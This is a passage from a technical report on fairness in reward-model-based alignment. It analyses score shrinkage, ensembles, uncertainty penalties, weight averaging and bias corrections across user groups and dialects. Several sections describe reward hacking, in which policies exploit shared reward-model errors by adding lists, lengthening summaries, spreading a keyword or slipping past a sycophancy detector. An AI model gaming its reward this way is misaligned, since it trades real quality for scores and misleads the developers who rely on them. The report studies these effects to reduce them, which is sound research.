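1. Under these assumptions, the average quality of responses with a given score is a straight-line function of that score.
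2. The slope of the line is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. Because the noise is independent of quality, the covariance equals the variance of quality, so the slope is λ.
3. Responses with an average score have average quality, so the line passes through the prior mean.

For example, suppose the responses to a prompt have an average quality of 5 with a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 1.04. The reliability is 1/2.04, or 0.49. A response that scores 8 then has an expected quality of 0.49 × 8 + 0.51 × 5 = 6.47.

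This estimate remains right on average after selection, because once we know a response's score, the other candidates' lower scores give no further information about its quality. In the earlier example of two groups of users with correlations of 0.7 and 0.6, the winners of best-of-100 score 3.58 and 4.18 above average. Multiplying these scores by the reliabilities, 0.49 and 0.36, gives 1.76 and 1.50, the same quality gains we calculated before.

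### Why the same response usually wins

Shrinking the scores of all candidates for a prompt by the same factor toward the same mean doesn't change their order, so best-of-n picks the same response. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) proves this for any correction that multiplies scores by a positive number and adds a constant. Shrinkage still gives the developer a more accurate estimate of the chosen response's quality.

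In reinforcement learning, the constant (1 − λ) × prior mean cancels, and the optimum depends on βλ instead of β. Uniform shrinkage therefore has the same effect as lowering the tilt strength β, which a developer could do directly. With normal scores and a reliability λ of 0.49, shrinkage reduces an effective β of 4 to 1.96, and the KL divergence falls from 8 nats to 1.9. An offset of 0.2 standard deviations then gives the favored group 60% of outputs instead of 69%. If the developer adjusts β to reach a fixed KL divergence, shrinkage has no effect on the outputs.

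When the groups are users, all the candidates for a prompt have the same reliability, so shrinkage leaves the benefit gap under best-of-n unchanged. In reinforcement learning with the same β for everyone, shrinkage can create a gap because it compresses the less reliable scores more. The gains are then 0.49β and 0.36β, as in the earlier example of compressed scores. If only average quality counts, this is the best use of a limited KL budget, since each nat produces more improvement for the group with the more reliable scores, but the other group improves less as a result.

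### When the groups compete

Shrinkage can change the winner if the candidates for one prompt differ in reliability. With correlations of 0.7 and 0.6, as noted earlier, it makes the two groups swap their shares of the wins. The reason is that the raw scores have standard deviations of 1.43 and 1.67, while the shrunk scores have standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.6. The noisier group now has the *narrower* spread, by the same ratio:

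| n | Noisier group's share after shrinkage | Its success rate relative to the other group's |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48% | 92% |
| 16 | 41% | 69% |
| 100 | 30% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 22% |

The groups are equally common and equally good here. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, it is a sign of adverse impact if one group's success rate is below 80% of another's. The shrunk scores already fail that test at n = 16.

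In the thresholds derived by Emelianov and colleagues, shrinkage is the strictest rule for the noisier group. To match a response from the more reliable group that scores 3 above average, a response from the noisier group needs 3 on raw scores, 3.5 if responses are ranked within their own group, and 4.1 with shrinkage.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the reversal with eight candidates from each of two groups and two places to fill. Choosing by raw score fills both places from the noisier group, while choosing by shrunk score fills both from the other group. The two best candidates actually came from different groups. Choosing by shrunk score is right on average, given what the selector knows, but it can be wrong in a particular case.

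Group-specific shrinkage gives the highest expected quality possible from the same scores, but equally good responses no longer have equal chances of being selected. Suppose two responses, one from each group, are both 3 standard deviations better than average. On raw scores, each is equally likely to score higher. After shrinkage, the one from the noisier group scores higher only 29% of the time. If that group consists of speakers of a dialect that the reward model has rarely seen, the correction puts them at a disadvantage because the developer lacks data on their dialect.

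When reliability differs by this amount, accuracy is a weak reason to prefer full shrinkage to equal success rates. Ranking responses within their own group equalizes the rates, and full shrinkage improved on it by only 0.02 standard deviations in the earlier best-of-100 example. The loss from equal rates could be larger if reliability differed more or if one group's responses really were worse, though Emelianov and colleagues prove an upper limit on it. They also advise checking which selection rule is in use before imposing any fairness rule, because equal rates help the noisier group if the selector shrinks scores but hurt it if the selector uses raw scores.

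### The choice of prior mean

An offset makes shrinkage harder to apply. If the reward model adds b(g) to every response from group g, and the group's average true quality is m(g), the expected quality of a response is

λ(g) × (score − b(g)) + (1 − λ(g)) × m(g)

A developer who knew b(g) could subtract it. But from scores alone, the developer can learn only the group's average, m(g) + b(g), so a gap between two groups' averages could come from a real difference in quality, an offset, or both.

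Shrinking scores toward separate group averages treats the whole gap between those averages as real. Suppose two groups are equally good and both have a reliability of 0.49, but the reward model scores one of them 0.2 standard deviations too low. Shrinkage pulls each group's scores toward its own average without moving the averages, so the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.41 standard deviations when measured against the smaller spread. Under best-of-100, the penalized group's share of winners falls from 38% with raw scores to about 26%.

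Shrinking toward a common mean is safer here, but it doesn't remove the offset. The deduction and the spread shrink together, so the order of the candidates stays the same and the penalized group's share remains 38%. If the gap instead reflects a real difference in quality, separate means give more accurate estimates. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to rate the quality of responses from both groups.

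The weight can also be wrong. Reliability is the correct weight if noise adds to true quality, but a reward model may already have compressed its scores for a group that it predicts poorly. Suppose its scores already equal expected quality, with standard deviations of 0.7 for one group and 0.6 for the other. An auditor who measures correlations with true quality of 0.7 and 0.6, squares them to get reliabilities and shrinks the scores again would cut the less predictable group's share under best-of-100 from 30% to about 6%. A safer weight is the slope of the line that best predicts true quality from the score, fitted separately for each group. In this example the slope is 1 for both groups, so no shrinkage is needed. Fitting the line also requires quality ratings.

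### A test in self-improvement loops

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested shrinkage on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers also measured accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used. With a fresh set of questions, their formula for the average amount by which the winner's measured gain exceeds its real gain is

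overstatement = (1 − λ) × σ × e(K)

Here λ is the reliability of the measured differences among the candidates, σ is the standard deviation of those differences, K is the number of candidates, and e(K) is the expected maximum, as before. The formula also reproduces the overestimates given earlier for the two groups of users.

When the models used only 16 questions to choose among rewrites, the winner's real advantage over the others was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. Shrinking the measured advantage by a reliability estimated from the loop's own records brought its average within 0.6 percentage points of the real one, instead of 5.0 points away.

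Better estimates did not lead to better final instructions. Hu and Tang ran a preregistered comparison between the usual rule, which accepts any measured improvement, and a rule that also requires the shrunk gain to be positive. The second rule can reject a measured improvement because it compares the candidate with the current version and its prior mean reflects that most rewrites do harm. With 16 questions, the second rule ended 2.1 points below the usual rule on average (p = 0.06), and it did significantly worse on grade-school math problems.

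One likely reason is that the loops reused the same questions in every round, which the formula doesn't account for. The current version had usually won partly by luck on those questions, so its inflated score already made it hard to replace. The prior also came from separate pilot runs, with only one for the math problems.

Shrinkage also did not correct errors that all the candidates shared, such as a dialect offset that affects every response in the dialect. Across 151 runs with 16 questions, it removed most of the overstatement on average, but in individual settings the reported gain was still off by between −8.5 and +5.8 points. Rescoring the first and current versions on 64 unused questions worked better, cutting the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

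### When correcting the estimate helps

Whether shrinkage is worth applying depends on what the estimate is for. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared nine corrections in simulated experiments where a company tests several versions of something and adopts the best performer. In one set of simulations, which imitated an online testing platform where 82% of the versions had no effect, shrinkage gave the smallest squared error in estimating the winner's value, although resampling methods overtook it as the number of versions grew. But the uncorrected averages gave the lowest regret, which is the loss from not adopting the best version.

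Users never see the score of the best-of-n winner they receive, so regret is the relevant measure for them. The estimate matters when a developer compares the winner with a fixed standard, for instance to decide whether it is good enough to use. It also matters in the variant of rejection sampling that keeps the highest-scoring pairs across all prompts. Selecting by raw scores would keep too many prompts from a group with noisy scores, and selecting by shrunk scores could keep too few.

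Berman and colleagues used empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the data being corrected. They caution that the estimated spread of true values is unreliable when there are only a few options, and that shrinkage can undervalue an option that really is far better than the rest. A developer who used the averages for just two dialects to estimate how much dialects differ in quality would face both problems.

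### Shrinkage in reward models

Several methods for language models use Bayesian ideas without shrinking the scores of competing responses. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) puts a normal distribution around each score but centers it on the original score, then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. *EBPO* (2026) shrinks the baseline in group relative policy optimization by pulling the average reward for a prompt toward the average over all prompts. This leaves the differences between responses to the prompt unchanged. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to shrinking scores, since its model starts from a prior over rewards and updates it using a few demonstrations. No published test appears to show how shrinkage changes each social group's share of winning responses or the group's gain in quality.

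Raj tested empirical Bayes on individual raters, using PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings by people from 75 countries. For each of 1,394 raters, he fitted a line that converts a reward model's score into that person's rating from 0 to 100. He then shrank the slope and height of each line toward the population average, more strongly for people with fewer ratings. The typical prediction error was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with personal lines without shrinkage, and 23.3 with shrinkage.

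Most of the improvement came from adjusting the height of the lines, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 8.6% for the full method. The improvement therefore mostly reflects that some people give higher ratings than others, which has no bearing on which response a person prefers. As the proof requires, the reward model ranked 68.3% of pairs correctly both before and after the correction.

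Demographic averages would have made poor priors for these raters. Of six traits, including age, education and region, only gender was significantly related to the height of a person's line, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. Raj reports that the reduction in error was stable across demographic subsets, but predictions still got worse for 28% of individuals. For people with about three ratings, shrinkage did worse than using one line for everyone, and it did better only once they had five. He recommends auditing minority raters separately, because shrinkage pulls estimates for people with few ratings most strongly toward the average, and these people may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups.

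## Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Shrinkage requires an estimate of how noisy the scores are, which a single score cannot provide. If developers train several reward models for the same task and the models disagree about a response, at least one of them must be wrong. Developers can average the ensemble's scores to reduce the noise, or deduct points from responses on which the models disagree.

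### Ways of combining reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for scoring a response with an ensemble:

- the mean of the members' scores
- the minimum, which is the lowest score any member gives
- the mean minus k times the variance of the scores, where k sets the strength of the penalty

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues also tried the median, and replaced the variance in the last rule with the standard deviation.

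Taking the minimum score penalizes uncertainty. If the ensemble members' scores for a response are independent normal draws with standard deviation u, the lowest of five is on average 1.16u below their expected value. The minimum is also a noisier estimate than the mean, with a variance of 0.45u² compared with 0.2u².

The arbitrary zero point of the scores causes a problem for some of these rules, because each member's scores for a prompt can be offset by a different constant. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the minimum and the median meaningless, since the minimum might come from whichever member has the lowest zero point. To fix this, they add a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero. A penalty on disagreement has the same problem, since the constants affect the variance. The mean does not, because averaging the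 constants shifts every score for the prompt by the same amount.

### What averaging removes

Each member's score can be split into three parts:

score = true quality + shared error + independent error

If the parts are uncorrelated, averaging m members gives

error variance of the mean = variance of shared error + (variance of independent error) / m

Adding members shrinks the second term toward zero but does not affect the first. Members trained on the same comparisons will probably share any bias in those comparisons, such as a preference for standard English.

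In the running examples, averaging five reward models with independent noise reduces the advantage of a noisier group but increases the advantage from a shared bias. When scores correlate with true quality at 0.7 for one group of responses and 0.6 for the other, the noisier group wins 70% of the time under best-of-100 with a single reward model and 58% with the average of five. But when both correlations are 0.7 and every model gives one group the same bonus, equal to 0.2 standard deviations of a single model's scores, the favored group's share rises from 62% to 66%. Averaging removes noise, so the scores track quality more closely, but the bonus also becomes larger relative to their spread and affects selection more consistently.

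Averaging models from different developers could reduce biases that vary between them, such as a preference for male or female pronouns. Averaging would not remove the penalty on software-translated African American English, which Mire and colleagues found in all 17 models they tested.

### Tests of ensembles

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. They trained five proxies on identical data, varying only the random seed, which set the data order and the final layer's starting values. In some runs they randomly reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human labelers.

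With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, neither the ensemble minimum nor the variance penalty led to overoptimization, but the ensemble mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 70% to 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger to avoid overoptimization, which lowered the gold score considerably.

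These results are strong evidence that ensembles reduce random error, but the experiment did not test a bias that all members share. It reversed labels at random, which does not favor any type of response. As in other gold-model experiments, any bias in the gold model would count as quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data, including human judgments of summaries and chatbot answers, and reached a less favorable conclusion. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each for every task. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out data. Yet, given the same 16 responses, two reward models built on different pretrained models ranked different ones first more than half the time.

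Ensembles whose members had different pretraining therefore did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n selection of summaries, the selected summary beat an unselected one 85.3% of the time with a single large reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately. Averaging the members' scores usually worked as well, or nearly as well, as more cautious ways of combining them.

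Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all the ensemble members shared. When the researchers trained a chatbot against an ensemble with varied pretraining, about half of its answers ended up containing lists. In the preference data, only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers had them, so an audit of the data would not have found a preference for lists. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

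The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses similar to the training data but underestimate it for unfamiliar ones, because the members all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A penalty on disagreement among members would then be smallest, relative to the actual error, where it is most needed.

Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, so developers have looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in their final layers, and others that add a small set of trainable weights for each member. In a comparison it cites, the ensembles with added weights were better at preventing reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the reward model. This fits the finding about pretraining, since members that share more of the network are likely to make more of the same mistakes.

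### Averaging weights instead of scores

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) reduced the required compute further by merging the reward models into one. They fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model, using different settings and data orders, then averaged their parameters. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model.

Their explanation of why this helps also suggests that it would not reduce a group bias learned in every training run. In their simplified model, a reward model recognizes a set of independent features, and each run learns a given feature with probability p. With many runs, averaging the scores gives that feature a weight of p, while averaging the parameters gives it p², because the feature has to be present in both of the model's layers. A feature learned in one run out of ten therefore keeps a weight of 0.1 when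 scores are averaged and 0.01 when parameters are averaged, while a feature learned in every run keeps its full weight either way.

Weight averaging therefore suppresses quirks of individual runs, such as memorized labeling mistakes. In an experiment with 25% of the labels reversed, the merged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an average of scores did. But if every run learns to penalize a dialect, weight averaging does not reduce that penalty. It could also weaken cues to good writing within the dialect. If only half of the runs learn those cues, their weight falls to a quarter, which would compress the dialect's scores and make it harder for its best responses to win. This follows from the simplified model, and the experiments did not test it.

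A language model trained against the merged reward model beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The judge was the AI model that had produced the training labels, so its biases would count as quality here too. The paper also reports that the method works best with a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model needs, because it delays the point at which quality declines. If developers respond by optimizing further, the effect of a shared offset can grow. By the normal formula, an offset of 0.2 gives the favored group 71% of outputs at 10 nats and 78% at 20. The paper acknowledges, in a passage quoted by the journalist Roger Montti, that the method does not completely remove biases in the preference data.

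Hahm and colleagues tested this limitation with their artificial trait, the word "AI", which accompanied better answers in the preference data. Before reinforcement learning, 19% of responses contained the word. They compared WARM with two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features. InfoRM limits how much information about a response can affect its score, keeping only what is most useful for predicting preferences. RRM adds artificial comparisons to the training data to separate preferences that depend on the prompt from those that don't, such as a preference for longer responses.

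| Reward model | Highest share of responses with the word | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Above 90% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |

A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement, so InfoRM and RRM limited the bias but also lost most of the gain in quality. They may simply have changed the language model less. Under best-of-n sampling, where the number of draws sets the pressure, the word spread at nearly the same rate with all three reward models, and quality also rose at nearly the same rate with all three.

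The trait was a keyword that the researchers had deliberately tied to quality, so the percentages don't predict what would happen to a dialect. But WARM's result is what its theory implies for any feature that every training run learns.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. Their method follows the principle of pessimism, which means choosing by a cautious lower estimate of each option's value. It has three steps:

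1. Take the internal representation that the reward model forms of a response, a long list of numbers, from one of its layers.
2. Train a second, smaller network to predict this representation, using ordinary responses from the starting model.
3. During best-of-n sampling, subtract k times the network's squared prediction error from each response's score.

The second network predicts well on responses like those it has seen and badly on unusual ones, so the penalty is larger for unfamiliar responses. The researchers trained it only on grade-school math problems (GSM8K), then tested it on those, on harder math (MATH-500) and on non-mathematical reasoning (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers when choosing among 512 responses from a 3-billion-parameter model:

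| Test | Reward model only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On the two harder tests, picking the most familiar response worked better than using the reward model. The paper's examples suggest that part of the benefit comes from format. For one problem, the reward model's first choice among 1,000 answers was long, wrong and missing the required final line. For another, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first.

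The larger networks had about half the prediction error of the smaller ones but, when used as detectors, gave slightly lower final accuracy, apparently because they also predicted unusual responses well.

The method's theoretical guarantee rests on strong assumptions. Responses are points in a space and follow a normal distribution. True quality depends only on a set of familiar directions in that space, and proxy reward is exactly right along those directions and wrong only outside them. If true quality has standard deviation a and the false part of the proxy reward has standard deviation s, ordinary best-of-n falls short of the best candidate by

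a × e(n) × (1 − 1/√(1 + s²/a²))

on average, where e(n) is again the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. This shortfall grows without limit as n increases. With a large enough k, the shortfall of the penalized version is at most k(√T + 2ε), where T is the average squared distance of a response from the familiar directions and ε is the error in measuring that distance. Since this bound does not depend on n, the penalized version does better once n is large enough. (The published bound has √(2T/π) in place of √T, which is correct only if there is a single unfamiliar direction. The conclusion is the same.)

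The assumption that quality never depends on anything unfamiliar to the reward model is doubtful for minority groups. If dialect speakers value a reply for qualities the model has never learned to recognize, the penalty lowers the reply's score as if those qualities were errors.

The best settings on GSM8K also gave familiarity most of the influence. After the researchers rescaled rewards and penalties to the same spread, a penalty weight of 0.8 worked best. If the reward gets the remaining 0.2 and is independent of the penalty, a group whose responses are half a standard deviation less familiar loses 0.49 standard deviations in the combined score. That would cut its share of the selected responses from 50% to about 29% at n = 16. The tests measured only whether answers were correct, so they could not reveal such a shift.

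### How a penalty becomes a group offset

Suppose two equally common and equally good groups of responses compete for the same prompt, and the reward model is less certain about one of them. If its uncertainty is u(A) for every response from group A and u(B) for every response from group B, a penalty of k times the uncertainty deducts

k × (u(B) − u(A))

more from group B. This is a score offset, and it reduces group B's share of the winners like any other offset. At the same time, if the uncertainty reflects real noise, group B's scores are more spread out, which helps it win when n is large.

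With correlations of 0.7 and 0.6, the noise has standard deviations of 1.02 and 1.33 when true quality has a standard deviation of 1. Each unit of k then deducts an extra 0.31 from the noisier group, or 0.22 standard deviations of the other group's scores. The table gives the noisier group's share of winners for a single reward model whose uncertainty is known exactly, with the shares under shrinkage for comparison:

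| n | No penalty | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52% | 47% | 42% | 37% | 48% |
| 16 | 59% | 50% | 41% | 33% | 41% |
| 100 | 70% | 58% | 46% | 34% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 70% | 54% | 38% | 18% |

The penalty outweighs the effect of the noise only when the number of draws, n, is small. The two effects cancel at about 16 draws when k = 1 and somewhere between 100 and 1,000 when k = 2. At the 10 to 30 draws of ordinary rejection sampling, a penalty of k = 2 or more would turn the noisier group's advantage into a clear disadvantage.

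A fixed penalty deducts too much when n is small and too little when n is large, compared with shrinkage, which maximizes expected quality. Shrinkage deducts more from higher scores, and winners have higher scores when n is large. At k = 3 and n = 100, the penalty raises the winner's average quality from 1.56 to 1.65 standard deviations above the mean, matching shrinkage. At n = 4, the same penalty lowers it from 0.67 to 0.65.

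In reinforcement learning, the crossing point has a simple formula when the errors are normally distributed. At tilt strength β, noise raises the log-odds of group B by β²(u(B)² − u(A)²)/2, and the penalty lowers them by βk(u(B) − u(A)). The two are equal when

k = β × (u(A) + u(B)) / 2

If k is larger than β times the average uncertainty, the penalty outweighs the noise term and the net effect disfavors group B. In the example, k = 1 cancels the noise term at a KL of roughly 1 nat, k = 2 at 3.5 nats and k = 3 at 8 nats. Because the noise term depends on the variance, a penalty on the variance with a weight of β/2 would cancel it at any β.

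That weight applies to the error variance of the score in use. If the score is the mean of five ensemble members with independent errors, its error variance is a fifth of the variance between members, so the right weight on the variance between members is β/10. A developer who chose a larger weight to guard against shared errors would deduct too much from groups on which the members happen to disagree, and would still not correct for the shared errors.

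All of this assumes that the penalty reflects real noise in the scores. There are two ways it could harm a group without correcting anything:

- *The responses are unfamiliar but scored accurately.* If both groups have a correlation of 0.7 and the penalty still treats one as less certain by the same 0.31, that group's share at n = 100 falls from 50% to 37% at k = 1.
- *The reward model has already compressed the uncertain group's scores.* Suppose scores already equal expected quality, so that the less predictable group wins 30% of the time at n = 100. A penalty of k = 1 on the remaining uncertainty cuts this to 23%. It can only lower average quality, because the original scores already gave the best possible choice.

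A rare dialect could easily be in the first position. Elle found that language models predict dialect text less well, so a network trained mostly on standard English responses would probably make larger errors on dialect ones. Those larger errors wouldn't establish that the reward model ranks dialect responses less accurately. An auditor could check by collecting responses to the same prompts in each dialect, then comparing both the penalties and the scoring errors, as judged by dialect speakers.

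### Uncertainty about the prompt

The prompt can also make a reward model uncertain. If a question in a dialect raises the uncertainty by the same amount for every candidate response, the extra penalty cancels out, like any other offset that depends only on the prompt.

Auditing average uncertainty by user group could therefore mislead, because the average mixes this harmless part with differences between responses to the same prompt, and those differences affect which response scores highest. Subtracting each prompt's average uncertainty first would isolate them.

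The constant part still matters if a developer selects training data across prompts, for example by discarding prompt-response pairs on which the reward models disagree. This selection is more likely to remove prompts from the less familiar group.

### When a model abstains

Discarding uncertain cases resembles selective classification, in which a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested the method on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In each, models tend to rely on a misleading cue, such as a person's gender when predicting hair color. They defined groups by combining the correct label with the cue, so some groups contained the cases where the cue points to the wrong answer.

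Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but it helped the worst-served groups least. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, answering only the half of cases where the model was most confident raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On the hair-color task, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more, because its most confident answers about that group were more often wrong.

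A difference in accuracy alone need not produce such a wide gap. Mire and colleagues found accuracies of 78% for standard English pairs and 74% for African American English pairs. If the margin between the better and the worse response is normally distributed with the same spread for both dialects, and the reward model skips the pairs it scores most closely, keeping 45% of the standard English pairs and 41% of the African American English pairs, accuracy rises to 91% and 88%. The gap stays at about 4 points, although slightly more of the African American English data is lost. The gaps widened so much in the experiments because the models were confidently wrong about particular groups, and a reward model that has learned a shared bias could also be confidently wrong.

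Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy in a training method that improves performance on the worst-served group. Models trained this way had similar accuracy across groups before abstaining, and abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. But the method requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to.

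## Removing the group signal directly, and checking that it is gone

Averaging reward models or penalizing their disagreement doesn't remove an offset they all share. A developer who knows about the offset can subtract it from the scores, or retrain the reward model so that it stops responding to the group. Either way, the developer still has to check whether the bias is gone or has shifted to features correlated with the group.

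### The smallest penalty that stops a trait from spreading

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They require a trait to be no more common in the outputs than in the starting model's responses. Among all distributions that meet this condition, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum. The solution takes three steps:

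1. The divergence from the ordinary optimum has one part that comes from changing the trait's overall frequency and another that comes from changing the balance among responses with the trait, or among those without it. Only a change in overall frequency helps to meet the condition, so the closest distribution leaves the balance within each group alone. Subtracting a constant λ from the score of every response with the trait does exactly this.
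2. Let m₁ and m₀ again be the averages of e^(βr) over the starting model's responses with and without the trait. Optimization multiplies the trait's odds by m₁/m₀, and the subtraction changes that factor to e^(−βλ) × m₁/m₀.
3. If m₁ is larger than m₀, the closest permitted frequency is the original one, so the factor must equal 1. Otherwise the trait doesn't spread, and λ is zero.

The penalty is therefore

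λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

If the groups' scores differ only by an offset d, then m₁ = e^(βd)m₀ and the penalty equals d at any β. If the scores are normally distributed with different spreads,

λ = difference in means + β × (difference in variances) / 2

and the right penalty changes with the optimization pressure. The table gives it for the cases used earlier, in units of the smaller spread:

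| β | Offset of 0.2 | Spread 10% larger | Spread 10% larger, with 0.2 deducted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

If a developer sets the penalty for the group with the larger spread at β = 2 but trains at β = 4, that group's share still rises from 50% to 70%. At high β, m₁ and m₀ are also hard to estimate from a few hundred responses because they depend on the most extreme scores. The developer can more easily measure how often the trait appears in the model's outputs during training and adjust λ until that frequency matches the starting one.

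The correction changes little else. With an offset of 0.2 and β = 4, it brings the favored group's share back from 69% to 50%, and the corrected model is only 0.08 nats from the uncorrected optimum, which is 8 nats from the starting model.

If the groups' rewards differ only by a constant offset, subtracting it also works for best-of-n at any n. When their spreads differ, the penalty needed to keep the shares equal grows with n, as it did with the uncertainty penalties. The within-group ranking described earlier avoids this problem.

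### What the penalty leaves in place

The penalty preserves the starting model's proportions, whether or not they are fair. In the video experiments of Cai and colleagues, tuning against HPSv2.0 raised the share of men from 90% to 96%. A penalty on videos of men would have held it at 90%. The penalty blocks only increases in the named trait, so the choice of trait matters. If the developer had named women instead, the penalty would have prevented tuning against HPSv2.1 from lowering the share of men to 61%. The same algebra gives the penalty for a different target. For example, moving from 90% to 50% adds log(9)/β to the penalty on men.

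Shapira and colleagues designed the rule for sycophancy, which they count as a fault wherever it appears. Dialect and gender are not faults, and a group's score advantage may partly reflect better answers. If responses in one dialect are better by 0.1 and also get a spurious bonus of 0.1, the rule subtracts the full 0.2. To remove only the spurious bonus, the developer needs quality ratings that measure the real advantage.

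Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, and the penalties may not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps the trait's average frequency constant. The frequency can still change a lot on individual prompts. Suppose the reward model scores one group 0.4 higher on half of the prompts and scores both groups equally on the rest, and each group starts at 50% of outputs. The single penalty is 0.2. At β = 4, the favored group then makes up 69% of outputs on the first half of the prompts and 31% on the rest, which averages to 50%. If a reward model favors male engineers and female nurses equally strongly, the single penalty can be zero, which leaves both biases uncorrected.

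The method also needs a detector that recognizes the trait reliably. Suppose the favored group has an offset of 0.2, and the detector misses a random fifth of the group's responses but makes no other mistakes. At 8 nats, the penalty reduces the group's share from 69% to 55%. At 50 nats, the share reaches 69% even with the penalty, because the responses that the detector misses keep their full bonus and become more common. Shapira and colleagues warn about this kind of exploitation. Their correction is so far only theoretical, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

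### Retraining on different data

Kumar and colleagues change the training data instead. Their results suggest that the bias comes from the data. Before preference training, the base models differed in which stated identities they favored, but after training on Reddit votes they all favored the same ones. Reward models trained on a dataset of machine-written answers tended to favor "I am white." over "I am black.", the reverse of the Reddit pattern.

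Their remedy adds three copies of each comparison to the data. In each copy, they put a randomly chosen identity sentence, or none, in front of each answer and keep the original label. The sentences then carry no information about which answer won, so training pushes their effect on the score toward zero. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the retrained reward model had almost no preference between "I am a woman." and "I am a man.", and the sentences disrupted its rankings much less. It ranked ordinary pairs about as accurately as before. Training with gender sentences also reduced the effect of race sentences, though less than training with race sentences did.

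The retrained model came to prefer answers with no identity sentence. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as an ability to recognize irrelevant text, but the random pairing does not train the model to have this preference. The preference could still put answers that mention an identity at a disadvantage.

The same method could in principle work for dialect, by adding copies in which one randomly chosen answer is translated into African American English. The translations would have to sound natural, because otherwise the reward model might learn not to penalize awkward translations without changing how it scores real dialect.

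Li and colleagues repair a reward model after training, using the GPT-4o answers from their audit. For pairs of answers written from the perspectives of different groups, they minimize

(1 − λ) × (difference in scores)² + λ × (change in the model's parameters)²

where λ is now a weight between 0 and 1. If λ were zero, a model that gave every response the same score would be a perfect solution, so the second term has to preserve the reward model's ability to judge.

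The repair reduced the average gap in agreement between demographic groups from 5.9 to 3.4 percentage points for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 5.5 to 3.1 points for a 3-billion-parameter one. These figures may be optimistic, because Li and colleagues tried several values of λ and reported the one that did best on the test data. The squared difference in scores between groups also fell by about 85%, but this is hard to interpret because multiplying every score by 0.4 would have nearly the same effect without changing any rankings.

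Li and colleagues describe the loss in reward modeling ability as a slight compromise of 8%. For the larger model, average benchmark accuracy fell from 91% to 82%, so its error rate nearly doubled. Part of the loss may come from the data, because two answers written from different perspectives also differ in substance, and training the model to score them similarly teaches it to ignore differences that may matter.

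Cai and colleagues went further and deliberately trained biased reward models. They built 2.94 million pairs of images, each pair showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing, and always labeled the woman as preferred. In a second dataset, they always labeled the man as preferred. They added about 540,000 ordinary comparisons to each dataset, so roughly 85% of the training pairs contained no information about image quality.

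Tuning the video generator against the reward model that preferred women cut the share of men from 90% to 65%, and tuning against the one that preferred men raised it to 98%. In log-odds, both shifts are about 1.6, even though the preference for men was twice as strong (1.53 standard deviations against 0.74). The size of a counter-bias therefore predicts its effect poorly. After tuning toward women, men made up 55% of videos of East Asian people but 70% of videos of Black people.

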